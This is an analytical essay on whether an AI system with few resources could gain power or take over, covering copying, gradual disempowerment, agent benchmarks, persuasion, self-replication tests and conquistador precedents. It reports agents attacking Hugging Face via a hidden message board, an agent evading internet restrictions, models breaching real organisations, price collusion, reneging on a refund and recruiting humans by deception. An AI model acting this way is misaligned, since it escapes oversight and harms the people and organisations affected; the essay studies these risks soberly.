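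All these omitted factors make the climb slower or riskier. However, the formula also leaves out the money the system could earn by working, which would help it. The formula includes only the returns on its savings.

### Copies and hired help

Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run a copy of the system and customers pay $2 an hour for its work. If they pay weekly, and the system spends everything it earns on running more copies, its workforce doubles every week and would grow about 134-million-fold in 27 weeks. The system would run out of customers before then, but the example shows that a lack of savings would not hold it back for long if its work was worth much more than it cost.

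Whether such a system could profit from its work depends on who else can run similar systems. If anyone can rent an equally good AI for $1 an hour, competition will push the price of its work down towards $1 an hour and the profit will disappear. To make money, a system that started alone would therefore need to be better than the AI anyone can rent, or do work that other AI systems refuse to do.

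Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest argument based on copying in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do more or less anything a remote worker can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times Google's workforce, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

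The argument doesn't depend on the AI being cleverer than people. Karnofsky compares the situation to a large, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they would have no bodies here.

Karnofsky's calculation shows how quickly AI workers could outnumber human ones in some kinds of work. It doesn't show that a system could reach those numbers from a small start, because the computers belong to the company. At $1 an hour, $10,000 would pay for a little over one copy running for a year, while 300 million copies would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. The system would have to steal the company's computers, use them secretly, or already be running on them because the company wanted it to. He also assumes that the copies cooperate with each other against people, to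 ask what would happen if they did.

The system would rely on people for physical tasks. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could use deception, threats, or genuine promises of better treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers for them. Ordinary payment would often be enough, since a contractor who gets instructions by email and money by bank transfer has little reason to ask whether the customer is human. This weakens the objection that an AI has no body. Payment would work less well for tasks that a contractor would recognise as dangerous or illegal, because the system would then need people who could keep a secret, and anyone it approached might report it.

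Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on the quality and speed of an AI's thinking. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate how fast a digital mind could run. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if matching one neural spike took a thousand switches in a row, the machine would think roughly 10,000 times as fast as a person. They add that it would never need to sleep, and could copy itself and share experiences between the copies.

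This estimate covers the speed that physics allows but not the number of processors such a mind would need, and a system that rents processors by the hour would have to pay for every one. A mind that thought 10,000 times as fast but cost 10,000 times as much per hour to run would produce no more thought per dollar than a slow one. It would still have an advantage when an answer is worth more today than next year.

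Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that small intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones that compound quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who weren't cleverer than the people they conquered but had somewhat better technology and strategy. Cortés arrived in Mexico with only a few hundred soldiers, but he won with the help of many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. So his victory is better evidence that a small force can succeed when others supply what it lacks than that it can succeed alone.

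### What people hand over willingly

Many people who worry about AI would reject the assumption, made so far, that the system has to gather its own resources. Companies already give AI systems computing power, accounts and authority to act because they expect to profit from it. A system that a company puts in charge of a large budget has substantial resources from the start.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines that once AI can control robots well, people rush to build billions of them for profit. In his scenario, companies run entirely by AI systems are faster and cheaper than companies that rely on human decisions, and gradually drive those companies out of business. The owners build the machines and switch them on themselves, and nobody takes the machines from them.

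Most American firms don't use AI yet, so most of this handover is still to come, but the argument depends on the direction of change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation in this way, without any AI plotting to take it.

They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. A government that ignored its citizens' basic needs would eventually run out of money or people willing to follow its orders.

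If AI does most of the work, this dependence disappears. Wages fall as a share of income, so ordinary people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what those people want. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens than states that rely on taxes. If its police and soldiers are also machines, the government no longer depends on people who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

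Each decision along the way makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than its rivals and loses business to them. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence worries that its enemies will not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon have, so fewer could do the work if anyone wanted to give it back.

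Societies usually correct problems in one part by using another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this may fail because companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If a government protected people by paying them an income from AI profits, they would depend on it more than ever, while it would depend on them less.

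This is a plausible account of how people could lose power, but it doesn't show that any particular AI would gain it. The systems might have thousands of owners who want different things, and each system might do exactly what its owner asked. Then no single system would achieve a large goal of its own, even if people had lost control completely. A system with its own goal could use what people gave it only where its tasks allowed or where nobody checked. But it would start with accounts, staff and authority that an outsider might spend decades trying to acquire.

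### Can people take it back?

A customer who doesn't like what an AI system is doing can cancel the contract, and a developer can switch the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate decisions without losing power. They may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims that people would lose power permanently has to explain how all of these would disappear.

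In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing many processes that reinforce each other and hardly any that counteract them. In their account, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people notice what is happening to them, form opinions and organise. The expectation of very powerful AI might set off a major social conflict before such AI exists, and the outcome could slow the handover, reverse it, or send different countries in different directions.

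That is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička's own list of neglected social processes includes lock-in, where early choices make later ones harder to change, and lock-in would help make the handover permanent.

How easily people can withdraw what they have granted an AI probably depends on how long ago they granted it and what they gave up in return. A firm that tries an AI bookkeeper for three months can go back to its old one. A country that had let AI run its tax system for twenty years without training any tax officials would still have the legal right to switch it off, but might be unable to collect taxes the next day. A firm that withdrew alone would also lose ground to its competitors, so it would have reason to wait until they agreed to withdraw too.

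## What have AI agents achieved so far when acting in the real world?

AI agents have run shops, hired people, persuaded strangers to give to charity and broken into other organisations' computers. (An AI agent here is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out with tools such as email or a web browser, and uses the result to choose the next one.) But in each case somebody else supplied the computers and usually the money. One shop in San Francisco also lost roughly $40,000 in five months under an AI manager.

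### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, lets agents run small businesses to see how well they do. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had language models operate a simulated vending machine. They kept each task very simple to test whether a model could stay on course for a long time. The agents' performance often got worse the longer they ran. Backlund and Petersson also pointed out that the skills involved, acquiring capital and managing resources, could be used for harm as well as good.

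The second version of the test has more complications. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, these include suppliers who act against the agent's interests, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that each agent starts with $500 and that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

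| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Strong human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | about $63,000 |

The first three scores come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the fourth, from July 2026, comes from TechFeed. Opus 5 ended the year with about 22 times its starting money. That would be extraordinary growth for an investor, but the amount is only 18% of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could make. The growth couldn't continue for long, because one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks.

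A simulated market is also easier to exploit than a real one. The suppliers in this one are language models too, and an equation determines how much customers buy. Some of the profit came from conduct that would drive customers away from a real shop. For example, TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, points out that researchers can learn little from a final balance about why an agent did well or badly.

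Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, about $3,200. Opus 5 made over a third less against capable rivals than alone. The objector would predict this, but it was a single round and the two tests differ in other ways. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices by email, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

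### Real shops

AI agents started running real shops on a very small scale. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and the agent had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The experiment went badly at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

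A second phase used newer models and better tools, including software for tracking customers. Anthropic added another machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. The profit came from real sales, but the agent was selling to the staff of the company that made it, in that company's offices. The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still ran into legal trouble.

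Agents did worse in a less friendly setting, when a newspaper let one run a kiosk in its offices while a second acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The most informative is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna started with a three-year lease, $100,000 and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. The founders had to sign the lease themselves.

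Luna then got a good deal of human help by paying for it. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two of them. It found painters online, instructed them over the phone and paid them when they finished. It also hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves. So at this scale, money can make up for the lack of a body, as the last section claimed.

It was much worse at making a profit. NDTV put the loss at $13,000 in the first month. In its first weeks, it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, so the shop stayed shut for three days.

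By September, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which draws on other German news reports. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic a similar amount for using its model. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

At about $8,000 a month, the losses would use up the rest of the money in seven or eight months. It isn't clear whether these losses include the AI bill. If they do, the shop would still have lost about $20,000 with free computing, and if they don't, the true loss is closer to $60,000. The AI cost about as much as the shop took in, and the shop also had to pay for rent, wages and stock. New shops often lose money at first, so five months is too short to conclude that this one will fail.

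Luna also needed more supervision than one might expect of an AI running a shop. Etailment reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before the dismissal, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Petersson is pleased that Luna treats its staff kindly, but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests.

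### Freelance work

An agent with no shop could sell its labour online. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests whether current agents are good enough to do that, using projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects' average price was $632.60, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human experts then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether it is at least as good, in the sense that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the agent's work meets this standard.

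The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, often childlike, and more than a third were incomplete. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

By July 2026 the top score had risen about sixfold in less than a year, to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement is due to more generous conditions. The Center, which developed the test with Scale Labs, gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. It also raised the budget for each project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. With so few projects, luck alone could also move a score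 of 15.8% by several points either way.

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly what an agent could earn. Suppose Fable 5 took on projects at random, was paid only for those that met the standard, and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive ones. It would earn 15.8% of $632.60, or about $100 per attempt on average. Computing could cost up to $150 per attempt, so an agent that used its whole budget each time would lose money. It could do much better by taking only the kinds of work it is good at, if it could identify them.

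An agent might not be able to tell when its work is poor, since the Center found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The Center also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched human scores. The judge then rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human experts gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture, a mismatch that a paying client would probably have noticed.

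Freelancing also involves more than the test covers. Scale Labs left out projects that require direct contact with a client, physical work or a long wait to judge the result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. An agent working for itself would also have to find clients and persuade them to trust it.

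### Winning people over

An agent that can't pay people for help might be able to persuade them to help for free. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems. The study compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

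In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
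|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader in the first two experiments outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain.

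The AI seems to have won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

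Producing text quickly costs little, so the result is more relevant to a cheap system than it would be if the advantage came from rhetorical skill. But the result also suggests that the advantage would shrink where people don't read long messages.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

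The sums were tiny, however, and participants earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost roughly £2 in pay and raised 21 pence more for the charity. People who choose to talk to a stranger in a paid survey may also be easier to persuade than people who receive an unexpected message. And giving pennies to a famous charity is a much smaller commitment than renting a server for an unknown party or keeping its secrets.

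The effects also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A system could use persuasion to get one quick favour, but these results are poor evidence that it could win lasting supporters with a single conversation. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would do better.

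The researchers expect that in many real campaigns, reaching people will matter more than skill at persuading them. An agent with few resources would have to pass identity checks on websites and messaging services, and get some of people's limited attention, before it could persuade anyone.

### Working for long without help

METR measures what it calls a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

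$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^k}$$

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the time horizon at 50% success, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of 12 hours has a 50% chance of success on a task that would take a person 12 hours, though the AI may finish it in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and in May METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said its latest figures were not robust. Time horizons have therefore risen steeply, but the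 values for the newest models are quite uncertain.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for an agent acting on its own, because some failures can't be undone. A programmer can discard a failed attempt and ask for another, but an agent can't retry after wiring its savings to a fraudulent supplier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. A system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would therefore manage 80% on tasks of just over three hours. This ratio makes k about 0.86 in the formula, and if the curve held at higher reliability, which is uncertain, the same system would reach 99% only on tasks of under five minutes.

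Time horizons also seem to be a poor guide to how well agents do many kinds of work other than software. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs in the Remote Labor Index that take people longer. Agents did some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at some that a person can do quickly, such as writing down a piece of music. A system that runs a business needs to be competent at every essential task, so its worst skill may matter more than its longest time horizon.

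The shops are in some ways a better test of working alone because losses carry over, so a bad order in April leaves less money for May. Luna has kept going for five months, which no agent in the first Project Vend experiment could plausibly have done, but people have corrected it along the way.

### Running copies of itself

A system that could pay for and run its own copies would be much harder to switch off. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for four parts of autonomous replication: getting resources, obtaining a copy of the model, installing it on new computers and keeping it running there. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

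The Institute later reported that success rates on the component tasks of replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that this does not show that a system could replicate under real-world conditions. There, a system would have to combine these tasks, and people might try to stop it.

If replication took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time. A system that could try ten times would still have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Retries therefore matter as much as skill, but the chance to retry depends on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone or uses up the money, which can't be learned from a simplified test.

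### Acting without permission

In 2026, agents also entered computer systems without authorisation. These cases are stronger evidence about the open world than any benchmark, because the targets were real and their operators were not expecting the agents. But all the agents were already running on computers that an AI company had provided, usually for a test.

In the largest case, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated from each other. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

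Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. It later paused part of its training for two weeks. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

The agents coordinated to an alarming degree in pursuit of a very small goal. This casts doubt on the assumption that a developer would immediately notice what its agents were doing. It is weaker evidence that such a system could build up resources, since OpenAI supplied all the agents' computing and they lost access to it once the company acted.

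Anthropic's cases took longer to become public. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. Malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The evaluations went back to April, so more than three months may have passed between the first breach and the announcement. Anthropic may have discovered the breach well before announcing it, so this gap doesn't show how long detection took. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

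In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 runs. All of them occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one run in twelve. This rate depends on the tasks and on how much access the agents had, so it doesn't apply to AI agents in general.

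In every case whose outcome is public, people found out what the agent had done, and the company still controlled the computers. These cases are a biased sample, though, because an agent that nobody caught would not be among them, and a careless operator might not have the reasons these companies have to look for incidents and report them.

### Which requirements have agents met?

| What a system with few resources would need | Where agents have shown it |
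|---|---|
| Hiring and directing people | In the open world, with a budget from Andon Labs |
| Making a profit from customers | In the open world, but in friendly offices |
| Entering other organisations' systems | In the open world, from a developer's computers |
| Escaping notice for days | In the open world |
| Persuading strangers to give money | Only in a paid experiment, for less than £1 |
| Turning $500 into $10,000 through trade | Only in simulation |
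| The separate parts of running its own copies | Only in tests |
| Covering all its own costs among strangers | Not shown |
| Keeping copies running on resources it obtained itself | Not shown |
| Holding on to resources once people try to take them back | Not shown |
| Repairing its own hardware and power supply | Not shown |

The objector can fairly point out that the last four rows list what would make a system independent, and that success in the other rows is no substitute. Luna could hire painters because Andon Labs had put money in its account, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could coordinate because OpenAI was running 1,200 of them.

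However, some of these gaps reflect what people have allowed agents to do, rather than what agents can do. Developers switch off agents that misbehave, so nobody has seen how long one could have lasted. Today's failures, such as being unable to run a shop profitably, are good evidence against a takeover in 2026, but scores for paid work are changing too fast for these failures to be much of a guide to 2040, let alone 2100.

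## Could people and rival AI systems stop it?

People and other AI systems would very probably stop a system that openly tried to take over the world from a rented server, but they would have far less reason to stop one that is useful to them. Several times in history, a small force has also ended up ruling a large population after joining one side of a local war.

### What opponents add

Unlike knowledge of how a metal bends, an AI's knowledge of its opponents goes out of date as they notice and adapt, and this happens faster the more the AI uses it. A thief who finds a gap in a bank's checks, for example, can use it only until the bank notices. Opponents also hide what they know, and at the start they own nearly all the money, weapons and computers.

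Grace describes how adaptation could cancel out a gain in ability. For example, customers may soon learn to resist much better advertisements, and brilliant AI prosecutors might face brilliant AI defence lawyers. Grace still thinks machines could often beat people in contests, because there is always room to be better than an opponent. But neither side gains an advantage if both can buy the same improvement.

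On the other hand, an AI can bargain with people, mislead them or set them against each other, which it can't do with a chemical reaction.

### Games that intelligence can't win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that no amount of intelligence makes up for a large enough shortage of resources. He assumes a machine 100 times smarter than a person at every kind of problem people solve. It would win or draw any ordinary game of chess. But Hoel thinks he could easily beat it if it started with only its king and pawns, although he is not a practised player. By the standard piece values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop or knight 3, pawn 1), the machine would have 8 points of material against his 39.

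StarCraft is a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and can't see most of the map. Hoel thinks great human players with a 30-second head start would probably beat the AI consistently. The AI might think 100 times as fast as they do, but the game would run at the same speed for both. He also thinks intelligence often matters less as games get more complicated, because predictions get worse and numbers and position matter more.

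He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft match where the machine starts with one worker and the human player's bases already cover the map.

A simple model of battle, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, gives an idea of how much numbers can matter. If every fighter can shoot at any enemy, the strength of a side is

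$$S=q\,N^2$$

where N is the number of fighters and q is how effective each one is. A side facing ten times its own numbers needs fighters 100 times as effective to break even. Against a hundred times its numbers, they have to be 10,000 times as effective.

Hoel is right that some positions are hopeless however clever the player is, but it is harder to say whether an AI with few resources would be in one. He claims that nobody could win Conquer the World *consistently*, and a reader of the essay pointed out that the claim depends heavily on that word. A system with a 2% chance of success would not win consistently, but if 50 such systems each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%.

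The games also differ from the world in ways that matter. Chess pieces never change sides, and all of them obey one player. Both players know from the first move that they are in a contest and who the opponent is. Neither can grow stronger by selling the other something useful. In the real world, an AI's potential opponents have many different aims, most of them don't know that there is a contest, and some would gladly work for the AI if it paid them. (The world is harsher than a game in other ways. Bystanders can join in against whoever seems to be winning, and a loser may not get to play again.)

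Lanchester's formula also shows how much it matters whether opponents act together. A force of 10 would lose to 14 equally good fighters who fought together. If the 14 fought separately in two groups of seven, the force of 10 would beat the first group with about seven fighters left, then narrowly beat the second. If it also recruited three of the defeated fighters, it would start the second battle with about 10 again. Hoel's argument is therefore strong if a machine has to fight everyone at once, but much weaker if it can choose whom to fight and when.

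### Small forces that won

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three conquests that began with small forces.

| Commander | Own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | Captured the emperor at once; Spain's control was complete by 1572 |
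| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Richer and more populous states around the Indian Ocean | Took strategic ports, but not whole empires |

Cortés nearly failed. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Then the people of the capital rose against him, and he fought his way out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so at most about 1.2% of his army was Spanish.

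Better technology explains part of this, but Kokotajlo doubts it explains all of it. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar places. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, while the Incas had apparently never heard of it.

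In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined, because conquest is mostly about convincing people to obey and each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might therefore not need a spectacular new weapon. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

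Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the conquistadors. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they claim that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others. They think a strong advantage in only one or two respects might be enough for an AI to do the same.

"Repeatedly" is fair, but we also need to know how often the side with these advantages lost. The United States had better technology and far more money than North Vietnam, and still lost the war. That is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and also for the view that the side with more resources always wins.

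### Objections to the precedents

Historians of the conquests mostly reject the idea that a few Spaniards defeated an empire. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and argues that it is misleading to ask how so few men did it. Peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards for their own political reasons, and local leaders often started the alliances themselves. According to Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part.

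Kokotajlo agrees that local allies were crucial, so this objection changes the lesson of the conquests more than it refutes it. The conquests are poor evidence that a small force can defeat a large population, but better evidence that it can join one side of a large war and end up in charge. The Tlaxcalans probably thought they were using the Spaniards against an old enemy, and at first they were right. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. A government that used an AI against its rivals could lose control to it in the same way.

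The role of disease in these conquests is harder to assess. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and a plague had reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. Matthew Barnett and others argued that Kokotajlo had greatly understated the effect of disease. Kokotajlo first added the caveat that such conquests are possible "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, and Afonso succeeded without any epidemic.

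If disease had cut the strength of an empire of five million by 90%, Cortés's 500 men would have faced odds of a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one, which is still very long. But a society that loses most of its people may lose an even larger share of its strength, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out. Historians still disagree about how much disease mattered. The books that Dyck reviews move away from it as the main explanation, while StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by Jason Sharman, calls it more decisive in the Americas than military superiority.

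Sharman, a Cambridge professor, also weakens the example of Afonso. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states elsewhere. They held mostly small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia. This kind of expansion is a poor model for an AI that wants to rule, though it fits one that wants a profitable niche.

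The conquerors weren't entirely on their own either. Kokotajlo says most of the fighting happened without much help from home, but accepts Afonso got more reinforcements than Cortés or Pizarro. Cortés and Pizarro may also have needed to claim they represented a great king before anyone would hear them out. And Spain kept sending people for decades after the first victories. An AI's nearest equivalent to reinforcements is more copies of itself, and to run them it needs computers that other people own.

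Finally, conquests become famous because they succeed, so the famous ones may not be typical. Kokotajlo replies that three such successes from one small region in one short period can't be chance, and that the Americas had no other large empires for the Spaniards to fail against. But other Spanish expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated on the coast in 1520, set out for Florida in 1527 with about 500 Spaniards, as many as Cortés had taken to Mexico. CNM's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*, a chapter from a college textbook, reports that only four survived. Pedro de Alvarado, one of the conquerors of Guatemala, crossed the Andes in 1534 to seize the northern Inca lands. Dyck describes how Alvarado lost many people in the snow and then found that a rival had got there first.

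Asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, between one in seven and one in four parties succeeded. The count depends on what we call an attempt, but a rate in this range is far too high to ignore, even though it leaves failure more likely than success.

An AI today would also face better-informed opponents than Pizarro did. News of a takeover attempt in one country would reach every other country within minutes, and people have spent years discussing how one might go. Still, the AI would have read the whole history of human conflict, while its opponents would have only a few years' experience with capable AI.

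### How much of an advantage is intelligence?

Grace doubts that greater intelligence reliably beats other advantages, and gives several examples. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't control them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average. Many people who get rich through mental ability, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it to an audience rather than by using it to plan.

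These comparisons have obvious weaknesses. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything. Clever people often want things other than money, and they differ from average people much less than a superintelligence would. Grace anticipates this last objection and answers it with chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. The gap between amateur play and random moves may be 400 to 2,800 points, so people can differ from one another by about as much as an ordinary player differs from one who moves at random. That is a good answer for chess, but it doesn't tell us how much better than the best people it is possible to be at politics or war.

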